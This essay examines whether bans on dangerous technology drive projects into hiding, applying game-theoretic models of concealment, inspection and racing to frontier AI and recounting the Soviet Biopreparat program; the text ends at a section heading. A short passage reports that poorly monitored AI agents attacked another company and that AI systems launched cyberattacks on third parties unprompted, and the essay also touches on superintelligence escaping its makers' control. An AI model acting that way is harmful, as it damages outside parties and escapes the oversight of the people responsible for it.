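# Suppression that drives dangerous programs underground, from Biopreparat to AI

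## The claim that coercion drives dangerous projects underground

A common objection to banning a dangerous technology, the "driven underground" argument, is that people who want the technology badly enough will carry on in secret, and that their work will be more dangerous than the work the ban stopped. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on scientists to give up whole fields of research, including nanotechnology. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that this would only push those fields underground, where development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and where terrorists and other irresponsible people would monopolize the expertise. Kurzweil objected to broad bans but accepted narrow ones, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

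The same argument now bears on frontier AI developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI systems. Campaigners and some lawmakers want to stop them from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti points to a bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on September 8, 2026, and to legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced in the United States. Both would ban superintelligence at home and work towards an international ban. If the underground argument is right, such laws could reduce the number of AI projects but increase the danger.

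### What "coercion", "open" and "hidden" mean

Coercion here means any pressure meant to stop a project against its owner's will: a legal ban, denial of supplies, sanctions, sabotage or armed attack. A hidden project is one whose owner conceals its existence or true purpose from those who would stop it. A weapons laboratory visible from the road is hidden if its owner calls it a vaccine plant.

An open project is one whose owner declares its existence and general purpose. It need not be open-source. A company can keep its code and results private and still run an open project, because the authorities know that the project exists and what it is for. A group could also release one model for anyone to download while concealing another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Its catalog of 28 ways to check a research ban puts the search for covert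 projects in one group and the monitoring of declared high-risk organizations in another. The two can overlap, since a declared company may do forbidden work on its own premises, and that work is a hidden project even though the company is open.

### Five steps

The claim is a chain of five predictions, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Some coerced developers continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, discussed below, gives the critics' reason for expecting this of states.
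2. Those who continue hide. They have other choices: a company can move to a country without a ban, and a powerful state can simply defy the coercer in plain view. Such projects may be dangerous, but they are still open.
3. Hidden projects take less care than the same developers would have taken in the open. A hidden project has no regulator and can ask few outsiders for advice. On the other hand, its managers may dread an accident that would give them away.
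4. Hidden projects are harder to monitor. This is nearly true by definition, so what needs testing is how much harder, and for how long.
5. These harms outweigh the gain from the projects that coercion stopped or slowed.

The claim starts from the prediction that some will continue dangerous work despite a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the critics' view that each state has an incentive to defect from a moratorium even if all would be better off keeping it. The paper's own game-theoretic model, however, yields conditions under which a moratorium serves a state's self-interest. Where those conditions hold, the prediction fails, because a state that wants to stop has no program to hide.

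Coercion raises the total risk only if the projects it drives underground become dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of stopping the others. Suppose ten open projects each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined chance of just under 10 percent. If coercion stops nine and the tenth continues in secret, the hidden project would have to become roughly ten times as dangerous to cancel the gain. More generally, if coercion stops a fraction s of equally dangerous projects, each remaining project must become more than 1/(1 − s) times as dangerous before the total risk rises. If coercion stops only half of them, doubling the danger of the rest is enough to cancel the gain. This calculation leaves out the benefit of delay. If coercion delays a project by five years, everyone else has five more years to prepare.

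The claim is hard to test because some projects are more dangerous than others to begin with. The developers who defy a ban may be the most reckless, and they might have been just as reckless without it. Anyone who compares hidden projects with the average open one could therefore mistake existing recklessness for an effect of coercion. The right comparison is with what the same developers would have done if nobody had coerced them. There is also a selection effect, because the hidden programs we know about may not be typical. Historians can study only those that somebody discovered or whose members talked, and the programs that stayed secret may have been smaller, more disciplined or luckier.

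### Four kinds of coercion

A ban without inspections puts little pressure on a determined violator, so it can produce hidden projects without much coercion. The standard example is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty signed in 1972 and in force since 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union broke it with a large secret program, much of which ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization set up in 1973.

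A ban with inspection adds verification, which means the inspections, measurements and data exchanges that others use to check that a party is keeping an agreement. The longest-running model is nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspection makes a banned program harder to hide. It also lets a state show a rival that it is complying, which may remove one motive for cheating, the fear that the other side already is.

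Denying supplies works whether or not the developer obeys. In AI, this is mainly done through export controls, by which states limit foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, described a more thorough version to Nautilus for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. The plan relies on a concentrated industry, in which a single Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. But a developer cut off from supplies can openly try to build its own, as Fithian notes that China has been doing with limited success. The underground argument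 does not describe that response.

Sabotage and attacks destroy equipment or kill and frighten staff, which gives whoever rebuilds a reason to hide the new site. An attack can also end inspections and break the inspectors' continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is. Once that record has a gap, inspectors may be unable to account for all the material even if the owner lets them back in. For AI, the Berkeley plan would need a register of existing chips, and a gap in that register would raise a similar problem.

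These differences limit what any historical case can prove. Soviet conduct under the BWC is evidence about a ban without inspection, but it is much weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors and no direct evidence about bombing.

### Who would do the coercing

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes scenarios in which an AI project could be stopped by a coordinated international halt, by states that threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or by a single national project that takes control of AI development worldwide.

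Under a halt, a treaty body would do the coercing. Governments would join willingly, so the coercion would fall mainly on their own companies, on states that stay out and on later governments that change their minds. The Berkeley proposal, for example, assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Fithian told Nautilus that forcing a superpower to pause would be far harder than winning its consent.

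A rival state has less credibility. If it keeps building AI while sabotaging a competitor, the competitor will reasonably conclude that the rival wants supremacy, whatever it says about safety. A treaty that binds both sides gives less reason for that suspicion.

Coercion could also come from a developer that has built a safe advanced AI first and wants to stop all later ones. The forum post *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that the United States and China will do this if they build superintelligence without major international reform. They might offer other countries money and technology, and would use force if they had to. The post objects that this would limit invention itself for everyone outside the two countries, perhaps forever. Such a developer might be unusually good at finding hidden projects, but the prospect of one gives other states a reason to hurry, and perhaps to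 hide their work, before it exists. Those states would also have to take the developer's word that its own AI was safe.

### Why a single careless project could matter to everyone

Most industrial accidents harm workers and neighbours, but AI failures can already do harm further away. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that a swarm of poorly monitored OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, and that systems from several laboratories have mounted cyberattacks on third parties by themselves. OpenAI runs open projects in the sense used here, so openness does not guarantee care.

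The larger fear is superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the premise that anyone who builds it, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If so, stopping nearly all projects may not be enough. The draft says that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today, but that governments may build them as they come to understand the stakes, and that such facilities could undermine the agreement. Readers who doubt that a superintelligent system would escape its makers' control will see less danger, mainly from misuse and military advantage, and can accept a ban that some projects evade.

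### Who argues what

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in AI development. She predicted that illegal laboratories would form in countries that paused and would "presumably" put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to countries without a pause, whose governments would use the chance to get ahead. Much of this forecast is about researchers and laboratories relocating. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would leave out major countries, and a laboratory that moved to one of them would not need to hide. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* goes further and describes hypothetical covert programs in North Korea or Iran and black-market systems built by criminals, but does not show that criminals could afford them.

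In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, accepts that development might go underground and that an uncooperative actor would then be the first to reach superintelligence. It does not dispute that a project that stayed hidden would be careless, but it argues that hiding would be hard because large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, need too much energy and too many special buildings to escape notice. It proposes an international treaty and the tracking of GPU sales. States that refused to comply would face sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. One of its proposed thresholds is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. PauseAI also supports a pause on better algorithms, but admits that this would be harder to enforce because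 software is harder to trace than hardware.

*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on deterrence. It grants that some people might start an underground network to share results, but estimates that a legal ban on publishing new algorithms would stop almost every corporation and about 99.9 percent of individuals. It leaves the rest to police and intelligence agencies. By the arithmetic above, the remaining 0.1 percent would have to become a thousand times as dangerous to cancel the gain. However, the percentage is a guess, and the estimate covers people and companies but not governments, which can run secret programs without fearing their own police.

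One participant in an online forum wrote that driving all AI research underground would be a cause for joy. Each breakthrough builds on the one before, the commenter argued, so small groups that cannot publish would each have to make every discovery themselves, and progress would slow enormously. The commenter was replying to someone who feared that a pause would make safety research harder and, if it covered only private companies, would put military AI at the frontier within about three years. The commenter later added that driving the field underground was desirable but very unlikely to happen. The argument is much stronger for small cells of researchers than for a state program, which can employ thousands of scientists and let them talk to one another.

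These positions differ on how much care can achieve, so two people could agree on every fact about hidden programs and still disagree about whether to coerce. Belrose thinks that researchers are learning to make AI systems behave as intended by working on the systems themselves. On that view, a move into secrecy would sacrifice some of that valuable learning. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. If they are right, a careful project is hardly safer than a careless one, and the danger depends on how many projects there are and how fast they move.

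Both sides also argue from the history of arms control. In 2023, Belrose argued that the ban on chemical weapons did not make a global pause plausible, because advanced AI would bring a far greater military advantage than chemical weapons. In a 2025 exchange, supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI, cited the BWC as proof that hostile powers can cooperate. A commenter objected that the treaty had no verification and that the Soviet Union had violated it. One of the organizers replied that this history was why their text asked for enforcement and verification, and that an equivalent of the IAEA able to inspect AI companies would already help a great deal. Such a body would help only if governments let its inspectors in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a key open issue whether anyone could verify an agreement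 to restrict superintelligence and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring it required.

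## What models predict when a developer can hide

A developer facing a ban has to weigh what its project could still earn in secret against the chance that somebody finds out. Suppose success is worth V to the developer. Secrecy lets it keep only a share s of that value, since a hidden project cannot openly sell its product or hire everyone it wants. Outsiders discover the project with probability d, and discovery costs the developer L, whether in fines, prison terms, sanctions or bombs. Working in secret is then worth sV − dL and quitting is worth nothing, so the developer hides if

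sV > dL

and otherwise quits.

If V = 100, s = 0.6 and L = 200, the secret project is worth sV = 60. The developer hides when d is 0.2, because the expected penalty dL is 40, but quits when d is 0.35 and the expected penalty rises to 70. It switches at d = 0.3, where the expected penalty equals the project's value. A coercer who cannot improve detection can get the developer to quit by doubling L to 400, which raises the expected penalty at d = 0.2 to 80.

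The formula slightly overstates the benefit of hiding because it assumes a developer keeps its winnings after discovery. If discovery also ends the project, the condition becomes (1 − d)sV > dL, and the switch comes at a d of about 0.23. Because d covers the project's whole life, slow projects run a larger risk. A 7 percent chance of discovery each year adds up to about 30 percent over five years. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models secret nuclear programs, assumes that the chance of detection never falls below 10 percent, however good the concealment. If that floor applied every year, the total risk for the developer in the example would pass 30 percent in the fourth year.

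A developer can also defy the ban in public. It then keeps the full value V but is certain to face the penalty L, so open defiance is worth V − L. With d at 0.2, the developer defies openly if L is below 50, hides if L is between 50 and 300, and quits if L is higher. With these numbers, the developer hides only when the penalty is moderate. A superpower that nobody can hurt much has little reason to hide, while a company may well quit if its directors would certainly go to prison.

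Once a developer is hiding, heavier penalties give it more reason to stay silent if the authorities punish a confession as severely as a discovery. With a penalty L of 200 and a detection probability d of 0.2, confessing brings a certain penalty of 200, while quietly closing the project brings an expected penalty of 40. Doubling L raises these figures to 400 and 80, so the gap between them also doubles. A developer that stays silent may stop work, but nobody learns what it built or who has copies. Better detection narrows the gap, and so does a lighter penalty for developers who confess. In the first example, that penalty would have to be below 40 for confession to be the better choice.

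### From one developer to the total risk

If ten open projects each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent. If a ban stops eight projects and the other two hide, each hidden project would need a risk of about 9.6 percent for the total to return to 18.3 percent. Secrecy may also make a project less likely to succeed. If it halves the chance of reaching a dangerous capability, a hidden project that does reach it would need a 19.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for the total risk to be the same as without the ban.

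| Projects that hide, out of ten | Break-even risk per hidden project | Break-even risk if secrecy halves the chance of reaching dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 5.0% |

A ban can also increase the total risk. Suppose there are only two projects, both open, and each carries a 2 percent risk. If both respond to a ban by hiding and becoming less careful instead of stopping, and the risk from each rises to 5 percent, the total rises from 4.0 to 9.8 percent.

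The assumption that projects fail independently is a strong one. If all ten used the same method and a shared flaw made either all of them fail or none, their combined risk would be 2 percent, the same as for one project. Stopping eight would not reduce the risk, and two hidden projects at 5 percent each would be worse than ten open ones. Real projects probably fall between full independence and this case, because developers copy one another's methods but make their own mistakes.

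The calculation also assumes that projects don't affect one another's risk. Competition can make developers hurry, so stopping eight projects might make the remaining two safer. But open developers can warn one another about accidents, and two hidden projects would lose those warnings. The published models deal mainly with these reactions between rivals.

### Striking without proof

The hide-or-quit condition takes the chance and consequences of discovery as given. In models of preventive war, by contrast, a rival decides whether to attack based on what it can observe. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a state that can make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If its adversaries can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails. Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that the state does not invest because it knows that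 doing so would bring a preventive war.

Secrecy undermines this kind of deterrence. A state that can hide its investment may be tempted to finish the weapon before its adversaries can stop it. Its adversaries know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Even a state with no weapons program is therefore at risk, because it cannot easily prove that it has none.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can work on nuclear weapons over time and an observer that sees its efforts and progress imperfectly. Without an agreement, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the program advances and when the observer learns of it, so the same strategies can produce a surprise bomb, a crisis over a suspected breakthrough or a war that the observer starts by mistake. In the appendix,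 Bas and Coe show that the danger of war ends once the state has the weapon, because the observer then prefers to make concessions. Secrecy is therefore most valuable just before the program succeeds, when an observer that could see its progress clearly would attack.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the Bas and Coe article, lists sabotage, better intelligence and the ability to strike among policies that may discourage some potential proliferators but encourage others. This supports part of the argument that suppression drives programs underground, but it gives no reason to expect that the encouragement will usually outweigh the discouragement.

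In a later model, Bas and Coe find that a deal to end a nuclear program is most likely when the program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to offer the state more, and the other side can enforce it with immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects the better late offer will refuse an early one and keep working. An amnesty for developers who confess to hidden AI projects could create the same incentive if its terms improved as the projects advanced.

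*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies preventive conflict to AI. State A is developing powerful AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage over State B. Only A knows whether it would use that advantage to violate B's sovereignty. A can send a signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to attack before A succeeds. In this game, B knows that the project exists and is uncertain only about A's intentions. A state hiding its project could not send the signal without revealing the project, so a rival that discovered it would have less reason to believe in that state's restraint.

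Work on sabotage of AI projects is less formal. Barnett and Scher observe that deterrence by threat of sabotage requires the main projects to be secure enough to keep their AI away from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere. This deterrence fails when a project is well hidden, because rivals cannot threaten a project they do not know about. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the centralization needed for tight security would make a state's project more vulnerable to a single military attack.

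Such an attack may be unlikely between the leading AI powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction, that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, and that cyberattacks probably wouldn't stop that activity. If so, L is small for these two countries, and they would have more reason to defy a coercer openly than to hide.

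### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors, even if secrecy causes wars that both sides would rather avoid. In each round of the model, state A either offers state B a settlement or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, both states know at once. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. A never detects an attempt that B did not make.

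Without inspections, the two can make a deal that B will keep if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward. G is what B gains by having the new arms instead of being punished for cheating, and δ is a number just below 1 that discounts the next round. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the net temptation to cheat.

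In an invented example with λ = 0.1, G = 10, k = 0.2, S = 3 and δ = 0.95, A needs at least an 18 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt in each round. Halving the available reward, S, to 1.5 raises that minimum to 47 percent. This resembles the hide-or-quit condition, but here the loss of a reward largely takes the place of a penalty. A coercer who offers nothing for compliance therefore needs a higher chance of detection.

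Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, some imperfect level of inspection will always make a deal possible, even if B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly. With good enough monitoring, cheating would leave A no worse off than having no deal.

But inspections usually reveal more than that. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A may be unable to convince B that it will not use what it learns. B then accepts only as much openness as is safe, and if A needs more to detect cheating, they reach no deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the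 world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

An AI developer that turns inspectors away may be hiding a forbidden project, or it may be protecting trade secrets or military systems that run on the same computers. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if a coercer uses inspectors' reports to choose targets, even compliant states will have reason to keep inspectors out.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what the treaty forbids. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can check the first ban at a few large plants. Turning the material into weapons involves small, quick activities that could take place at many military bases, so checking the second ban would expose many more secrets. By the same reasoning, a ban on the largest AI training runs should need less intrusive inspection than a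 ban on research into better algorithms. States with a free press and civilian-owned facilities also risk less by opening up than states that keep such facilities under military control.

### Races between partly blind rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In their model, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If this applies to real developers, secrecy has one advantage that the underground argument leaves out, because rivals won't rush to beat a project they don't know about.

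*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) compares the safety choices that states make with different information about one another's capabilities, and examines how the effect of that information depends on how decisive winning would be. Their approach is a reason not to treat transparency as a single thing that is always good, since knowing how capable a rival is may have a different effect from knowing whether it has kept a promise to stop.

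Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study that promise. They point out that teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so none can respond to a rival's choice. In their own model, two firms advance their technology until they stop for good. Each firm profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's. The leader's progress also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and then want to stop too.

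The result changes if a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps going, and the danger continues to grow. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop. With fast detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, but the firms overshoot the stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

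The danger in this model is that a cautious firm races because its rival could not tell if it stopped. Secrecy can therefore make open projects more dangerous as well as hidden ones, an effect the break-even calculation leaves out.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the news than to stop at once. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. Modest improvements in verification could therefore fail to stop the race.

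*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which firms can slow down as well as stop. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1, and a firm creates risk only when it runs ahead of that knowledge. Firms' latest systems stay secret until they are deployed, after a lag of L (here a length of time, not a penalty). A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can see it. If safety knowledge advances at half the top speed and the lag is a year, that lead equals six months of work at top speed.

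Whether the firms can keep to the safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they cannot, however short the lag. If it is moderate, they can only if the lag is short enough. If it is high enough, self-preservation alone can hold them to the safe pace, even with a long lag. Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting independent evaluators inside the firms to reveal progress before deployment. The projects in their model are open, so declaring a project is not enough if its real progress stays private.

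### Cheating during an AI pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) contains the published model closest to a hidden AI project under a treaty. In the model, two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly continued development while the leader paused, it would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed. The countries pay for monitoring, and either can restart its program if it catches the other cheating in time.

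Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an effective response, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheater who faces a probability p of timely discovery can expect 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). This equals the 2.5 from compliance when p is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter cheating, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A coercer who wants to prevent nearly every hidden project would need much better monitoring than one who only wants to make cheating unattractive.

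The deterrent weakens as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring computing power, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has less time to find the project and respond, and adequate monitoring costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for both countries to accept after month 18.9. Halving its cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit comes at month 10.9.

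Rivals of similar strength have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were equally capable and any lead were decisive, the cheater would win at once and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Gan's deterrent also fails if racing is too dangerous. The game's payoffs assume fairly mild risks, but in the scenario from which Gan takes many of the other numbers, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed this would rather let the cheater go ahead than restart and add to the danger. However good the monitoring, the leader's threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race more survivable. With those figures, the agreement can begin only after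 6.1 months and lasts until month 10.4. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone therefore need another response to a hidden project, such as shutting it down.

The model probably understates some difficulties. It assumes that every discovery is true and public, so nobody responds to a false alarm. It also assumes that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, which, as Gan notes, leaves out Coe and Vaynman's problem. Other assumptions exaggerate the temptation to cheat. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success, but in the same calculation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

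*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets out conditions under which a moratorium would serve a state's own interest, which helps identify states that would want an agreement. Gan's model is more useful for judging whether those states could trust one another to keep it.

### Possible outcomes without odds

These models can refute a claim that something must happen or show that a danger is logically coherent, but they cannot show how often such outcomes occur. The hide-or-quit condition shows that a ban need not create hidden projects, and Gan's example shows that detection need not be nearly certain to deter them. Debs and Monteiro illustrate a coherent danger by giving a reason for attacking on mere suspicion.

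One reason is that nobody has measured V, s and L for a government that wants superintelligence, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values the game assigns to survival and strategic control. Small changes in the numbers also matter a great deal. If an unrestrained AI takeoff has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, Gan's agreement can start immediately but lasts only until month 0.1, because cooperation is worth less when it prevents less harm.

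Better numbers would not always make it possible to predict what developers will do, because some games have several equilibria. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms with moderate trust might stop at once or race until disaster, given the same technology, profits and risks, and the model does not determine which.

Political scientists face the same difficulty in explaining war. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions thought to cause war must also exist among states that do not fight, because if those conditions reliably predicted which states would fight, states would recognize them and adjust. Similarly, secrecy and fear may precede many preventive attacks but also exist in many rivalries that stay peaceful.

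The models may also predict too much war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that existing models of shifting power do so because they assume that states know about shifts in advance. When states instead have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and keep revising their estimates, war is still possible but less common. A government watching a rival's AI program would be similarly unsure how far the program had come and whether its next system would change the balance of power.

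## Biopreparat: what documents and defectors show

The Soviet Union began the largest biological weapons program in history in 1928 and kept it secret from the start. It signed the treaty banning such weapons 44 years later and continued the program in secret, so the program is not a clear case of a ban driving dangerous work underground.

### Secret before it was illegal

In the wars Russia fought between 1904 and 1921, disease caused more casualties in its armies than weapons did. The Red Army's chemical weapons agency later set up a small laboratory to test whether disease could serve as a weapon, as Zilinskas recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). In 1928, a military council considered the results and issued a secret decree ordering an offensive and a defensive program. Leitenberg notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet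 Union* (2014), testimony for the US Congress, that no other country had such a program at the time, so Moscow was not copying a rival.

Moscow also had no ban to evade, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of bacteriological weapons but not their development. The *Russia Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington, says the Soviet Union read the protocol as a promise not to strike first. The Kremlin still wanted secrecy. In 1938, the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an aggressor. Zilinskas writes that the civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had biological weapons.

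By the late 1960s, the program was making little progress. Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on Soviet biology, and most microbiologists knew little modern genetics. Many senior officers also thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, later claimed that the military command had considered ending it.

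### A treaty and an expansion, 1969 to 1975

In July 1969, Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons program, proposed a treaty that banned research and provided for on-site inspection. President Nixon ended the American offensive program on November 25, 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1972. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries removed the research ban and the inspections.

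At the end of that year, according to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union signed the BWC on April 10, 1972, and set up Biopreparat by secret decree in 1973. Leitenberg notes in 2013 slides published by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, that the Soviet Union claimed to have no biological weapons when it ratified the treaty in February 1975. The new program was well under way by the time the treaty came into force on March 26, 1975.

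### How large the program was

Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. Leitenberg gives the same range for the facilities. The staff figures are less certain because they come largely from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999), in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes even higher figures to Alibek. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, collected several lower ones.

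| Staff | What the figure covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | Whole program | Alibek, in Issues in Science and Technology |
| 65,000 | Whole program | Smithson, drawing partly on Alibek |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Biopreparat | NTI |
| 25,000 | Biopreparat, including civilian work | Russian press report of 1992, in Leitenberg |
| 6,500 to 25,000 | 20 facilities | US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1994, in Leitenberg |
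| At least 6,000 | 12 declared facilities | Russia's declaration of 1993, in Leitenberg |

The figures differ partly because the sources count different things. Biopreparat also made ordinary civilian products, and in 1996 Leitenberg could find no information on what share of its staff did forbidden work. He still judged the Soviet research program to be at least ten times as large as the American one at its peak.

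Other researchers dispute some of Alibek's claims. Smithson, citing Alibek's memoir among other works, writes that the Soviet Union assigned biological agents to its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012) that the Soviets never finished or tested such a delivery system. Leitenberg adds in the CISSM slides that Alibek did not mention one when American officials debriefed him. Leitenberg also rejects an allegation, repeated by Alibek, that the Red Army used a biological weapon at Stalingrad in 1942. The CIA and the Pentagon thought that Alibek exaggerated how much the program produced. But Smithson notes that when Americans later visited production plants such as the one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, they found an astonishing capacity.

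### Cover stories and clearances

Outsiders knew Biopreparat as a pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise, and some of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products. A directorate of the Defense Ministry secretly paid for the weapons work, supplied most of its staff and was its only customer. A general ran the organization, and its managers were officers on loan from the military.

The managers also told employees different stories, which they called legends, depending on their clearance. According to the CISSM slides, the first story was that an institute did civilian work. Employees with more access heard that it was for defense against biological attack, and only those with the highest clearance learned that it was for offensive weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. Smithson describes a fourth level, for people who needed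 to know about particular weapons.

Not everyone believed the official stories. Domaradskij remarked that only someone very naive could fail to see what the work was for. Smithson writes that new scientists noticed heavily guarded buildings nearby and found it odd that they could not discuss their research with colleagues in the next laboratory. Many objected to the work but believed that quitting would have extreme consequences.

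Few of the scientists could have objected that the work was illegal. Those at Biopreparat say that nobody told them about the BWC. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print its first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks. Scientists at the military institutes did learn of the treaty, but their superiors assured them that the United States was breaking it. KGB officers gave similar briefings at Biopreparat and never offered any evidence.

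Even at the top of the government, only four people are known to have had full knowledge of the program by 1990, according to the slides: Mikhail Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defense industry. Members of the commission that oversaw weapons development presumably did too. No legislature or independent committee could ask whether the program was worth having, and Leitenberg suspects that it got out of control, with enormous production capacity but no way to deliver weapons to most of the United States. The treaty only partly explains this lack of oversight. Zilinskas reports that Brezhnev's Politburo left nearly all weapons decisions to the military, including those about nuclear weapons, which were legal.

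### Why the program grew

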